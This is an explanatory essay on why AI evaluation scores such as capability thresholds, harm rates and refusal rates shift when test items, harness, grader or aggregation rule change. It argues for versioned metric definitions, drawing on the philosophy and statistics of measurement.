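# Versioned definitions for AI evaluation metrics: keeping capability thresholds, harm rates and refusal rates comparable

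## What has to match before two AI evaluation scores can be compared?

An AI evaluation is a test in which someone gives an AI system a set of tasks or requests, records what it does and scores the result. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic evaluate their major models before release, and Anthropic publishes the results in a document called a system card. Government bodies and independent companies also run tests. The results inform decisions about whether to release a model, who may use it and which filters to put around it, and can also help organisations choose which system to buy. Consistent evaluation practices are "only beginning to emerge", according to *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released in January 2026.

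### Three kinds of figure

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer's safety policy requires stronger safeguards or other action. The developer writes the threshold and announces when a model has crossed it. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* sets two levels. High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and Critical capability could open unprecedented ones. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model at High until it has sufficiently minimized the associated risks. A model at Critical also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. Two months later, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber the same rating and released it only to a small group of vetted customers,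 according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the company's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model at CB-1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, while a model at CB-2 could replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. Deciding whether a model has reached a threshold is a yes-or-no judgement based on many tests. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi agreed with Anthropic that a later model fell short of CB-2, but still asked what higher number would have put it over the threshold.

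A harm rate is the frequency of harmful outputs or events per stated unit, such as a prompt, a conversation or a user. Developers often publish the share of harmless responses instead. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports a slightly lower harmless response rate on single prompts than its predecessor, Claude Opus 5, had, mainly because of requests about illegal substances. Such rates affect decisions about whether a model is ready to launch and which safeguards it needs. Those decisions can depend on the quality of the tests, as Anthropic acknowledged in a post described in Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*.

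A refusal rate is the share of a stated set of requests that a system declines, under a stated rule for what counts as declining. A developer wants a high rate on harmful requests, but refusing a request that its policy allows is an error, called over-refusal. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a test that Scale AI built with a US government centre and ran on roughly 30 models. The test has 600 chemistry questions with both benign and dangerous uses, and the models answered in most scenarios even when they recognised a question as potentially dual-use. A developer has to decide how tightly to set its filters. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 in cybersecurity, knowing that its classifiers would block some benign requests.

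### The parts of a score

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) divides an evaluation into its target, the task, the evaluated system with its operating context, the inputs, the evaluator and the metric. A coarser division is enough for comparing scores. Five things determine a score: the tested system, the test items, the harness and its budget, the grader, and the rule that turns graded responses into a single figure.

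The tested system is usually more than a model. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities by AI scientists from several countries, uses "AI model" for the program that turns inputs into outputs and "AI system" for the model together with components such as content filters. The tested system therefore includes the model's version, its settings (such as how much randomness it uses and how long it reasons before answering) and its safeguards. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes, recommends recording whether safeguards were on and which company hosted the model, because two providers may serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities. Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent (a system that takes actions over many steps) without the additional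 safeguards it applies in production, so the resulting refusal figures are for a different system from the one its customers use.

Test items can be a fixed list of questions or a sample of real conversations. The evaluator decides how many requests of each kind go into a fixed list, while the mix in a sample of real conversations reflects prevalence, meaning how common each kind of request is in actual use.

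The harness consists of the prompts, tools, memory and control code through which the evaluator runs the model. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that a model may finish a long task in a harness that preserves the state of the work and retries failed actions, but never finish it in a plainer one. The budget sets how much text, time or money the model may use and how many attempts it gets. Both are part of elicitation, the evaluator's effort to draw out a model's strongest performance or its failures. If a score is still rising when the budget runs out, OpenAI recommends reporting it as performance under that harness and budget, and as a lower bound on what the model can do.

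The grader is the person, program or model that scores each response. Evaluators now often use a language model for this, and the International Network advises them to check its verdicts against human judgements on a representative sample. Two graders can disagree about the same conversations. According to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*, Anthropic has Claude assess conversations for safety after it responds, and on one model this check caught 78% of the potentially harmful conversations that a separate classifier had flagged. Anyone reporting the number of harmful conversations in that traffic would have to say which grader they used.

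Finally, both scores must use the same aggregation rule. If a model attempts each task five times, the evaluator can count the task as solved when at least one attempt succeeds, or only when most do, or can average the results of all five. These are different quantities, although people may call all of them the success rate.

Metrology, the science of measurement, has a word for what such choices settle. The measurand is the quantity that someone sets out to measure, as its definition specifies it. "How cautious the model is" does not specify a measurand. "The share of these 200 requests that this system declines in at least three of five attempts, as judged by this grader" comes much closer. (How far a definition of this sort discovers a quantity, and how far it creates one by convention, is a question for the philosophy of measurement.)

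In a hypothetical example, a laboratory measures its model's refusal rate without writing down the definition. It sends the model 200 requests about household chemicals, five times each, with no outside filter. It counts a request as refused if the model declines outright in at least three attempts. The model refuses 60 requests, so the refusal rate is 30%. The laboratory then changes one input at a time, undoing each change before making the next.

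| Input changed | The change | Refused | "Refusal rate" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original set-up | 60 of 200 | 30% |
| Tested system | A filter in front of the model blocks 20 more requests | 80 of 200 | 40% |
| Test items | The laboratory drops 40 requests that the model always answered | 60 of 160 | 37.5% |
| Harness | A standing prompt describes the user as a chemistry teacher | 44 of 200 | 22% |
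| Grader | The grader also treats vague, partial answers as refusals | 90 of 200 | 45% |
| Aggregation rule | One refusal in five attempts is enough | 84 of 200 | 42% |

The model is the same in every row, and the laboratory could truthfully publish any of the six numbers as the model's refusal rate. A reader who saw 22% one year and 45% the next would conclude that the model had become far more cautious.

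### Three comparisons

Which inputs have to match depends on what the reader wants to compare.

In a comparison between laboratories, the models are supposed to differ, so the items, the grader and the aggregation rule have to be the same. The International Network says evaluators should always judge outputs by the same criteria, rubrics and graders. It allows more variation in how a model produces its outputs, since a prompt that suits one model may suit another badly. For OpenAI, the right set-up depends on what the evaluator means to claim. To claim that system A outperforms system B under a shared set-up, the evaluator fixes the tasks, scoring and budget, and uses either one harness or a standard set of harnesses chosen in advance. An evaluator who instead gives each system the set-up that suits it best should label the result as a comparison of whole systems. For a fair test, each company's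 safeguards should stay on when two products are compared and be switched off for both when the underlying models are compared.

Published scores often lack the information needed to check any of this. *Every Eval Ever* (2026), which proposes a common format for reporting results, describes cases in which different parties scored the same model or benchmark differently because of the harness. Capability thresholds are also hard to compare because each laboratory writes its own. OpenAI's High and Anthropic's CB-1 thresholds both concern help with harms that people already know how to cause, but they are worded differently, so a model could meet one and not the other.

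Comparing two deployments of one model requires the closest match. The items, grader, aggregation rule, harness, budget and model version must all stay fixed, and only the deployment feature under study may vary. For example, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are one model with two levels of safeguards, a stricter one for general use and a more permissive one for vetted users working in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. If both configurations received the same requests through the same harness, any difference in refusals beyond chance would come from the safeguards. In live traffic, the two harm rates could differ even if the safeguards were identical, because vetted researchers and the general public ask for different things. An analyst would first have to replay the same conversations through both configurations or reweight the two samples to a common mix of requests.

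Comparisons over time may be the hardest to keep clean in practice, even though one organisation usually controls everything. Only the model is meant to change, but evaluators also replace questions that have leaked or become too easy, improve their harnesses, and switch to a newer model as grader when the old one is retired. Each change may be sensible, but together they can leave the first and last figures in a series with little in common except a name. Ryan quotes Anthropic as writing in a post that when it calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means that the model "scored better on a set of evals someone built". That claim holds only if both models were given the same evaluations. If the figures come from live traffic, the mix of requests also has to stay stable, or the analyst has to correct for the shift.

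Thresholds also change over time. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes since the previous report. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August 2026. A reader who finds "Critical" in two OpenAI documents a year apart needs to know whether OpenAI meant the same thing by it both times.

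### What a version number would do

Software developers have long used version numbers to confirm that they are running the same code. Under a convention called semantic versioning, the part of the number that changed also shows how serious the change was. A dataset's version number fixes which items it contains and which answers count as correct. The International Network recommends semantic versioning for evaluations, with a new major version for significant design changes, a minor version for additions and adjustments, and a patch version for bug fixes. This is meant to let anyone trace a result to the exact version that produced it.

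This is useful but doesn't cover all three kinds of figure. The network's guidance leaves out refusal testing and tests of how likely a model is to behave in a given way, which are the source of many harm rates. Capability thresholds are set in policy documents, so the version numbers in the test code don't change when someone rewrites a threshold.

A versioned definition would fill that gap. It is a written, numbered statement of what a metric counts and how, with a rule for when the number changes. Its version number is easy to confuse with those of the model and the test set. The model's version identifies the system being tested, and the evaluator wants the score to reflect a change such as the one from Claude Opus 5 to Claude Opus 5.5. The test set's version identifies the questions. The definition's version identifies what is being measured, which can change while the model and the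 questions stay the same. In the invented example, the laboratory raised its refusal rate from 30% to 45% by having the grader count partial answers as refusals. The model and the 200 requests kept their version numbers, so readers could have learned of the change only from a numbered definition.

A test set can also change while the definition stays the same. Suppose the laboratory defines its refusal rate over the kind of requests that customers send about household chemicals. It can then draw a fresh sample each year by the same method and give the test set a new number without changing the definition, because the samples will differ only by chance and by any changes in customers' requests. But if the definition names the 200 requests themselves, replacing even one changes the quantity being measured. Dropping the 40 requests that the model always answered would change that quantity under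 either definition, because the remaining requests would no longer be a fair sample of what customers ask.

Versioned definitions take work to write and maintain, and some comparisons need them more than others. A developer that runs the same test on two deployments of one model on the same afternoon can probably manage with good records. A regulator who compares a capability threshold verdict from 2026 with one from 2028 needs a versioned definition. Most published harm and refusal rates fall between these cases, so whether they need one depends on the rate and the comparison.

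## In what sense is a quantity fixed by convention?

The invented laboratory could truthfully publish six different refusal rates for one model, and nothing about the model made one of them the real rate. Physicists had the same problem with temperature and time, which seem far less open to choice than a count of refusals. Philosophers have since developed several accounts of how much of a quantity people decide and how much they discover. Eran Tal's *Measurement in Science*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, surveys these accounts and treats most of them as answers to different questions. Some of these questions are about what a quantity word means or which facts the numbers represent. Others are about whether the quantity exists independently of measurement, or how scientists infer a value from an instrument's reading.

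### Thermometers and clocks

A liquid thermometer measures temperature by the liquid's expansion. Equal marks on the glass represent equal steps of temperature only if the liquid expands uniformly, and checking that requires another thermometer already known to be uniform. The Austrian physicist Ernst Mach, in *Critique of the Concept of Temperature*, collected cases of scientists who had overlooked this circularity. John Dalton found that no two liquids expanded exactly alike and judged mercury the nearest to uniform. Pierre Dulong and Alexis Petit wrote in 1817 that the expansion of glass is far from uniform at 300 degrees, and Mach asked what criterion they had for saying so. An 1888 treatise argued that because all gases expand alike, their expansion is probably uniform, but that agreement shows only that gas thermometers will match one another.

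Mach concluded that there is no "real temperature" for thermometers to approximate. Hot and cold states exist in nature, but the numbers for them rest on three conventions: the use of volume as the index of heat, the choice of substance, and the rule that turns volumes into numbers. A refusal rate rests on similar choices: refusals as the index of caution, a set of requests and a grader as the instrument, and an aggregation rule.

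The rule for turning readings into numbers can determine whether a scale has a lowest value. On the familiar gas scale, each degree stands for 1/273 of the pressure that the gas has at the melting point of ice. The pressure reaches zero 273 degrees below that point, so the scale has a lowest temperature. On a scale that Dalton used, the pressure is divided by 1.0179 for every ten degrees down and multiplied by 1.0179 for every ten degrees up. Repeated division never reaches zero, so this scale has no lowest temperature. Both scales put hot and cold bodies in the same order. Mach warned that a property of the numbers need not be a property of what they stand for, and that only experience could show whether there is a coldest state. Similarly, a model that scores 100% on a benchmark has reached the top of the scale, but it may still become more capable.

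Henri Poincaré (1913), in *The Measure of Time*, found the same circularity in measuring time. Nobody can lay one hour beside the next to see whether they are equal. Physicists at first took the beats of a pendulum to be equal by definition, then corrected their pendulums against the earth's rotation. Many astronomers later came to think that the tides were slowing that rotation, partly because the moon seemed to be speeding up more than Newton's law allowed. They were therefore defining time so that Newton's law would hold. They could have kept the earth as the standard clock without contradicting any observation, but the laws of mechanics would have become much more complicated. Poincaré concluded that no way of measuring time is truer than another, although one may be more convenient.

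Convenience in this sense is demanding, because a good choice of clock has to simplify the whole of mechanics. Experience can also conflict with a convention. Poincaré imagined two distant processes that start and finish together on one occasion. On a later occasion they start together under almost the same conditions, but one finishes first. A physicist who had defined durations by the rule that the same causes take the same time to produce the same effects would then have to give up the rule or explain the difference.

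### Definitions that tie a word to a procedure

Hans Reichenbach (1957), in *The Philosophy of Space & Time*, explained more exactly where the convention enters. He imagined a glass surface, flat except for a hump in the middle, above a flat opaque surface. Light from above casts the shadow of every measuring rod on the glass onto the lower surface. People live on both surfaces, and a force on the lower one changes the length of every object there, including people's bodies, to match the shadows. The people below would get the same measurements as the people on the glass, and would conclude that their surface also had a hump.

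Whether they could detect the force depends on its kind. If it were heat, copper and wooden rods would expand by different amounts and give different geometries. Reichenbach called such a force differential. A universal force affects all materials alike and passes through every barrier, so no direct test can reveal it. So nobody can discover whether two distant lengths are "really equal" until someone has defined equality of length. Reichenbach called such a stipulation a coordinative definition, which ties a concept to a physical object or procedure. One of his examples, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, is that a measuring rod keeps its length when it is moved.

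Only the earliest of these ties are arbitrary. Once they are set, observation can show later ones to be true or false. Reichenbach held that scientists compare the combination of physics, coordinating definitions and geometry with observation, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hans Reichenbach (1891—1953)*.

Reichenbach's distinction between universal forces and forces like heat is useful in AI evaluation. Suppose a grader becomes stricter after an update. An evaluator who has only that grader and new responses sees every model's refusal rate rise and cannot tell whether the models or the grader changed. But this change is more like heat than a universal force, because the evaluator can detect it by having the grader rescore last year's responses or by comparing its verdicts with human ones. Whether the grader has drifted is therefore a question of fact, but evaluators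 still have to stipulate whose verdict determines what counts as a refusal.

The logical positivist Rudolf Carnap used the term "correspondence rules" for statements that connect theoretical quantities to observation, such as the rule that if one body is warmer than another, its temperature is higher. His *Philosophical Foundations of Physics* (1966) introduces temperature through five rules, which specify when two bodies have equal temperatures, when one has a lower temperature than the other, which state gets the number zero, which state gets a second number such as 100, and when two differences of temperature are equal. The zero, the second number and the rule for equal differences are matters of choice. But the rules for equality and order work only because bodies happen to behave in an orderly way. If body A matched B, and B matched C, while A was clearly hotter than C, no choice of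 numbers could represent the facts.

The physicist Percy Bridgman took a more radical view, known as operationalism. In 1927 he wrote that a concept is synonymous with the set of operations used to measure it. Length measured with a ruler and length measured by timing a light pulse would then be two different quantities. By the same reasoning, every harness and every grader would define its own refusal rate, and correcting a misprint in the grading instructions would start a new series of results.

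Carl Hempel objected that operationalism multiplies concepts when science needs simple, systematic theories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists another objection, which matters more for evaluation. Operationalism makes every measuring operation automatically reliable, because a procedure that defines a quantity can't measure it wrongly. If a crude grader counted every response containing the word "sorry" as a refusal, nobody could criticise it for misclassifying a polite and complete answer, because the grader's rule would define what counts as a refusal.

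Bridgman allowed scientists to use one name for two operations as long as their results agreed within experimental error, and he wanted them to test for agreement wherever they carried a concept into a new domain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science*, he later gave up the claim that operationalism was a complete theory of meaning, and the philosopher Hasok Chang has defended a moderate version about extending concepts to new domains. The concept of refusal has had to be extended from chat models to agents. In a chat, a model refuses by declining to answer, while an agent may complete six steps of a task and stop before the seventh. An evaluator who calls both behaviours refusal has to say what they share, and should check whether the chat rule and the agent rule give the same result on tasks where both apply.

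### What the numbers on a scale represent

The accounts so far concern the meaning of quantity words, while the representational theory of measurement concerns the numbers and which arithmetic on them reflects anything in the world. Its standard work, *Foundations of Measurement* (1971) by David Krantz, Duncan Luce, Patrick Suppes and Amos Tversky, begins with objects and observable relations between them. For example, one rod can be longer than another, and joining two rods end to end makes a longer one.

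A representation theorem states the conditions under which numbers can mirror such relations. For rods, the conditions include that "at least as long as" is transitive, that the order of joining makes no difference, that joining the same rod to two others does not change which of them is longer, and that enough copies of a short rod will outreach any long one. If these hold, there is an assignment of numbers, φ, with two properties:

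- φ(a) ≥ φ(b) exactly when rod a is at least as long as rod b
- φ(a joined to b) = φ(a) + φ(b)

A uniqueness theorem then shows that any other assignment with the same two properties equals φ multiplied by some positive constant, so only the constant is left to choose. Changing from inches to centimetres, which multiplies every length by 2.54, is a permissible transformation because it preserves everything the scale represents. Squaring every number is not permissible, because the number for two joined rods would no longer equal the sum of their separate numbers.

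The psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales by the transformations they permit. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) applies Stevens's four main types to AI. The table uses some of Perrier's examples and adds the absolute scale, which Stevens introduced later for counts and probabilities.

| Scale | Permissible transformations | AI example | A claim the scale supports |
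|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Any one-to-one relabelling | A model's type of architecture | A and B are of the same type |
| Ordinal | Any strictly increasing function | Rank on a leaderboard | A ranks above B |
| Interval | x → ax + b, with a > 0 | A capability score from a statistical model of test answers | The gap from A to B is twice the gap from B to C |
| Ratio | x → ax, with a > 0 | Energy used in training | A used twice as much as B |
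| Absolute | None | Share of a fixed set of requests refused | A refused 60 of 200 |

The same figure can have different scale types depending on what it is used to represent. As a share of 200 requests, a refusal rate is on an absolute scale, so 60% is twice 30%. As a sign of how cautious a model is, the rate supports at most a ranking, unless someone shows that it supports more. One model may therefore refuse twice as often as another without it being clear what "twice as cautious" would mean.

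Averages of ordinal ratings can also mislead. Suppose a grader rates the severity of harmful responses from 1 to 4, and the ratings express only an order. Model A's two responses are rated 3 and 3, and Model B's are rated 1 and 4. Model A looks worse because its average is 3, against 2.5 for Model B. If the laboratory relabels the top level as 10, the order of the levels stays the same, but Model B's average rises to 5.5 and it now looks worse than Model A, although no response has changed. If the laboratory wants to publish an average, it has to decide how much worse each level is than the one below, and those weights become part of the metric's definition. It could avoid the problem by reporting the share of responses at the top level, which is none for A and half for B under either set of labels.

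Measuring length involves choosing how to combine rods as well as choosing a unit, though the uniqueness theorem might suggest that only the unit is a matter of choice. The philosopher Brian Ellis shows this with an example. Rods of 3 and 4 units reach 7 units when joined end to end. If we instead place them at right angles so that they meet at a corner, and define the "joined" rod as the one that spans their free ends, it is 5 units long by Pythagoras's theorem.

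Joining rods at right angles satisfies the same conditions as joining them end to end. The order of the rods makes no difference, and replacing one rod with a longer one lengthens the result. So there must be a scale on which right-angled joining is addition, and that scale is the square of ordinary length. Rods of ordinary length 3 and 4 measure 9 and 16 on it, and the rod that spans them measures 25, their sum. Longer rods still get larger numbers. But a rod twice as long as another on the ordinary scale is four times as long on the new one, so no change of unit turns one scale into the other.

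No measurement could show which scale gives the true lengths, because both record the same facts about the same rods. People still have good reasons to prefer the ordinary scale, and Poincaré's argument from convenience applies here too. A walker at a steady pace covers equal ordinary lengths in equal times, but on the squared scale the same walk, measured from a starting post, would seem to keep speeding up.

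Success rates involve a similar choice. Suppose one model improves from 50% to 60% on a test and another from 89% to 99%. Both gain ten percentage points, but the first model's odds (successes divided by failures) rise by a factor of 1.5 and the second's by a factor of about 12. The two scales always rank models in the same order, but the relative sizes of the gaps between models depend on the scale.

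Here, at least, evidence can favour one scale. The Rasch model, a simple tool from educational testing, assumes that

ln(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

where p is the chance that a test-taker answers a given question correctly. Adding the same constant to every ability and every difficulty changes no prediction, so the zero is arbitrary. But the equation also implies that if one question is harder than another for one test-taker, it is harder for all of them. If some AI models find the chemistry questions harder and others find the history questions harder, the equation fails, and a single ability score will misdescribe them.

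### Is there anything for a measurement to get right?

The conventionalist programme lost support in the 1960s. In *Conventionalism in Measurement Theory*, Ellis attributed this to two movements. Holists argued that nobody could draw the distinctions the programme required. Scientific realists held that accepted theories are literally true more or less as they stand, and so need no reconstruction. Ellis nevertheless thought something important had been lost.

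Realists about measurement hold that at least some quantities exist independently of how anyone measures them. The realist Joel Michell takes numbers themselves to be ratios between quantities. On this view, measuring a rod means estimating a ratio that already exists, such as that of its length to the length of the standard metre. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the main arguments for realism. Scientists speak of errors and try to reduce them, which is hard to explain if there is no true value. Newer methods tend to be more accurate than older ones. Different methods also often agree, which is easy to explain if they all measure the same independently existing quantity.

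Evaluators reason like realists whenever they complain that a grader missed some refusals. This is surely justified for a narrow question, such as whether a model supplied the recipe a user asked for. Michell is much more sceptical about broad attributes. He has accused psychologists of assuming that attributes such as intelligence are quantities, without seriously testing whether they have the necessary structure. Denny Borsboom and Gideon Mellenbergh replied that statistical models like Rasch's do provide a test, because they can fail to fit the answers. The dispute also applies to AI capability. An average over many benchmarks can always be calculated, so its existence is no evidence that models possess different amounts of one thing.

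Bradburn, Cartwright and Fuller (2016) raise the same doubt outside psychology. They ask whether a concept such as hospital quality refers to anything real, and contrast realism about such concepts with nominalism. Nancy Cartwright and Rosa Runhardt have described concepts, such as poverty, that have fuzzy boundaries, shift with context, and lose meaning when reduced to one figure. They suggest using a table of several indicators, or different measures for different purposes. "Harmfulness" and "caution" seem more like poverty than like length. A developer that reports separate rates for weapons, self-harm and fraud makes fewer assumptions than one that reports a single harmlessness score.

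Realism doesn't explain how anyone escaped Mach's circle, because people with only unreliable thermometers couldn't check them against the real temperature. Chang's answer is epistemic iteration, in which scientists alternately improve the concept and the instrument. People began with rough judgements of hotter and colder. They then built thermoscopes, simple instruments that respond to heat, and trusted them at first because the readings mostly matched those judgements. The thermoscopes proved more consistent than touch, so people began to use them to correct their sense of hot and cold. Numerical thermometers and better theories came next, and the theories led to better thermometers. Each stage keeps most of what came before and corrects some of it. Every stage rests on assumptions, but the results become steadily more coherent.

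Calibration is an example of a single step of this. An experimenter can use a mercury thermometer to test whether things expand when heated by first calibrating it against a constant-volume gas thermometer, which doesn't depend on the assumption that they do. Without that calibration, a critic could object that anyone using the mercury thermometer is already assuming the result.

Methods meant to measure the same quantity don't always agree. Methods of finding absolute zero, for example, once gave very different values. According to Mach, gas pressure put it at −273 °C and the expansion of mercury at −5000 °C, while Johan Gadolin's mixtures of water and sulphuric acid put it somewhere between −830 °C and −1720 °C. Each method relied on its own assumptions about heat. By Mach's time physicists used only the gas value, which they had connected to the idea of molecules losing all their motion.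 Methods that share a name may therefore not measure a common quantity until a theory explains why they should agree.

Tal and others have developed a related view, the model-based account of measurement. They separate an instrument's indication, such as a number on a display, from the measurement outcome, which is a claim about the object. An evaluator infers the outcome from the indication using a model of how the instrument, the object and the surroundings interact. If a grader marks 70 responses as refusals, the indication is 70. To report how many requests the AI model refused, the evaluator has to allow for how often the grader is wrong, and two evaluators with different assumptions about its errors can reach different outcomes from the same indication.

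Defenders of the model-based account object that the representational theory covers only the mathematics of scales and leaves out the process of measuring. Rizza (2025) replies that recent evaluations, including one by Tal, separated measurement theory from the scientific work that gave it its purpose. For evaluation metrics, it is easy to use the representational theory to work out which comparisons a score can support and the model-based account to work out what has to happen before anyone should trust the score.

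### The uncertainty in the definition itself

Part of the uncertainty in every measurement comes from the definition of the quantity being measured. The *International Vocabulary of Metrology*, the standard dictionary of the field, calls this part definitional uncertainty and attributes it to the limited detail in the definition. For example, the length of a steel table has no single value to a thousandth of a millimetre until the definition includes a temperature, because steel expands when it warms. A better ruler wouldn't reduce this uncertainty, so the total uncertainty of any measurement of that quantity is at least as large as its definitional uncertainty.

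The philosopher Paul Teller argues that the definition of a quantity always leaves some imprecision. For example, "the velocity of sound in air" assumes air of uniform composition, temperature and pressure. Removing all such idealisations would take an infinite amount of detail, so the phrase cannot refer to one exact value in nature.

The invented refusal rate shows how large the effect can be in evaluation. Suppose the laboratory defines its rate as the share of its customers' household chemical requests that the model declines, and tests a random sample of 200. The definition doesn't cover vague, partial answers, so the rate is 30% if they don't count as refusals and 45% if they do, as before. Chance alone gives the 30% figure a margin of about 6 percentage points either way at the usual 95% level. Testing 20,000 requests would shrink that margin to about 0.6 points, but the 15-point gap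 would remain because the definition would still leave open whether vague, partial answers count.

The definition should be made more detailed, but only as much as the comparison requires. A carpenter measuring a table doesn't need to specify its temperature, and a laboratory that only wants to know whether a model refuses almost everything or almost nothing can leave the treatment of partial answers undefined. But a laboratory that wants to report a five-point improvement has to define how partial answers are counted, and state the uncertainty that remains because a second laboratory may read the same words differently. If two laboratories write complete definitions that treat partial answers in opposite ways, they are measuring different things, so the gap between their results is not uncertainty.

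### What an evaluator may decide and what has to be found out

Whoever defines a metric can choose the unit, the population of requests, the treatment of partial answers, the number of attempts, the weights for different harms and who makes the final decision in disputed cases. None of these choices is true or false, although some suit a purpose better than others. A developer can likewise decide how much help towards a weapon should rule out a model's release. Whether a particular model gives that much help is then a fact about the model and the people who use it, and changing the definition does not change how much help the model gives.

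The facts also limit which scales are possible. If model A beats model B in chemistry and B beats A in cybersecurity, there may be no single order of capability for a score to represent. The evaluator can still rank the models by weighting the two subjects equally, but that ranking depends partly on the weights, so readers need to know them.

Theory also gives less guidance in choosing conventions for AI evaluation than it did in physics. Poincaré could prefer one clock to another because it made the laws of mechanics simpler. Evaluators have no comparable laws of refusal or harm that one definition would make simpler than another. They can check whether a metric predicts behaviour in actual use, or whether it correlates as expected with other metrics, but these are weaker constraints. A refusal rate therefore depends more than a physical quantity does on choices that a reader could not work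 out from general knowledge, which is a strong reason to write those choices down.

Whether a changed procedure still measures the same quantity depends on what standard the definition uses. Suppose a laboratory defines a refusal as any response that a particular grading program marks as one. Replacing the program then changes the quantity being measured, as Bridgman's strict view implies. Suppose instead that the laboratory defines a refusal as a response that a trained panel, following written rules, would say withholds what the user asked for. The program is then an instrument for estimating the panel's verdict. The laboratory can replace it with a better one without changing the definition, and can say that the old program was wrong about some cases.

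To justify keeping the same name, the laboratory has to run both programs on the same responses and compare the verdicts case by case, because the totals can match by luck. Each program might count 60 refusals among 200 responses, with only 40 in common. They would then disagree about 40 responses, 20 in each direction, and on another model with a different style of refusing, these disagreements might not cancel. Close agreement across several models is better evidence, but both programs could still share a bias, for example if the same company trained them on the same labels. The laboratory therefore also needs fresh verdicts from the panel. If the new program differs from the old one mainly where the panel agrees with the new one, the laboratory has improved its instrument. If the panel itself has received new rules, the definition has changed and needs a new version number.

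A laboratory might also follow Chang and let the definition improve. After a year of disputed cases, it may find that "withholding what the user asked for" covers two behaviours with different causes, and decide to split them. That would be progress in the way that the thermometer was progress over touch. Physicists could later work out how older temperature readings related to newer ones, but the laboratory can do the same for its own results only if it has kept the old definition and some of the old responses.

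### A proposed measurement theory for AI

Perrier has proposed bringing these traditions together in a formal theory of measurement for AI. He likens current AI evaluation to a wild west of results that nobody can compare. His theory would combine the representational theory, the mathematics of probability known as measure theory, and methods from metrology and psychological testing. It would also divide an AI system into five layers, from the hardware up to interactions with people and other systems, because engineers can measure power consumption directly but must infer a trait such as deceptiveness from patterns of behaviour.

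The most practical part is a declaration to accompany every measurement claim, which would improve on how most scores are published. The declaration lists four things: the things measured and the relations between them, the numbers used, the function that assigns numbers to things, and the transformations that leave the meaning unchanged. For the invented refusal rate, it would list the responses to the 200 requests, the proportions from 0 to 1, the rule that counts a request as refused after three declines in five attempts, and that no transformation is allowed. Anyone who then called a model "twice as cautious" would have to write a separate declaration for caution and defend its scale type.

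The declaration still falls well short of a versioned definition. It has no separate entry for the harness, the budget or the grader, so an evaluator could complete it without recording what moved the refusal rate from 30% to 22%. It also has no rule for when a change creates a new quantity.

Perrier also proposes requiring any AI observable to be a measurable function, in the mathematical sense, on the space of possible states of the system. He suggests that this could show vague notions such as "understanding" to be ill-defined. But the requirement is too easy to meet. The number of commas in a model's answers is a measurable function, and so is the output of the grader that looks for the word "sorry". The requirement has some value because it excludes claims that come with no procedure at all, but it doesn't distinguish good procedures from bad ones.

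Perrier presented the work as an extended abstract and promised a fuller treatment later, so it would be unfair to expect a finished theory. It contains no data or worked measurement of an AI system, and it does not prove that the conditions for an interval or even an ordinal scale hold for any capability or harm. Perrier acknowledges that a single scale of capability might not exist, because a system may do well on some tasks and badly on others. So far the proposal provides a vocabulary and the beginnings of a reporting template. The harder work is to take one metric in use, test whether it orders models consistently, and find out which changes of procedure preserve that order.

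## How far do scores move when the setup changes but the name does not?

The invented laboratory could report anything from 22% to 45% for the same model by changing the evaluation setup. Gaps that large also occur in real evaluations, although some setup changes affect scores much more than others and some gaps are due only to chance.

GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard multiple-choice science questions, is one of the simplest tests to run, since the evaluator needs only a prompt, the question and four possible answers. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, compared four widely used programs for running the test and found four different prompt wordings and three default temperatures (temperature controls how random a model's output is). When Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures on gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, its average scores ranged from 74%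 to 80%. A developer would report a six-point gain as progress, so it matters whether the prompts and temperatures caused this difference.

### What chance alone can do

If a model answers a share p of questions correctly on a test of n questions, the standard error of its score is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The standard error of a score of 77% on 200 questions is √(0.77 × 0.23 / 200), or about 3 percentage points. About 95% of scores fall within two standard errors of the true value, so a model whose true rate is 77% could easily score anywhere from 71% to 83%. The standard error of the difference between two such scores is larger, at about 4.2 points, so they would have to differ by about 8 points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

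That calculation overstates the role of chance here, because it treats each score as coming from a fresh sample of questions. Epoch AI used the same 198 questions throughout, so no setting could have had an easier set. The only remaining source of chance was the model's inconsistency between runs. Suppose a model always answers 124 of 200 questions correctly, always gets 16 wrong, and has an even chance on each of the other 60. Its expected score is again 77%, but only those 60 questions vary between runs, so the standard error falls to 1.9 points. A gap of 5.4 points between two single runs would then be unusual.

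The reported six-point range is slightly larger than that, but 74% and 80% were the lowest and highest of several results, and chance produces wider gaps between extremes than between two settings chosen in advance. Epoch AI found the differences statistically insignificant and saw similar variation when it kept the same implementation. The range is therefore not good evidence that prompts or temperature mattered, though more runs, compared question by question, might still reveal a small effect.

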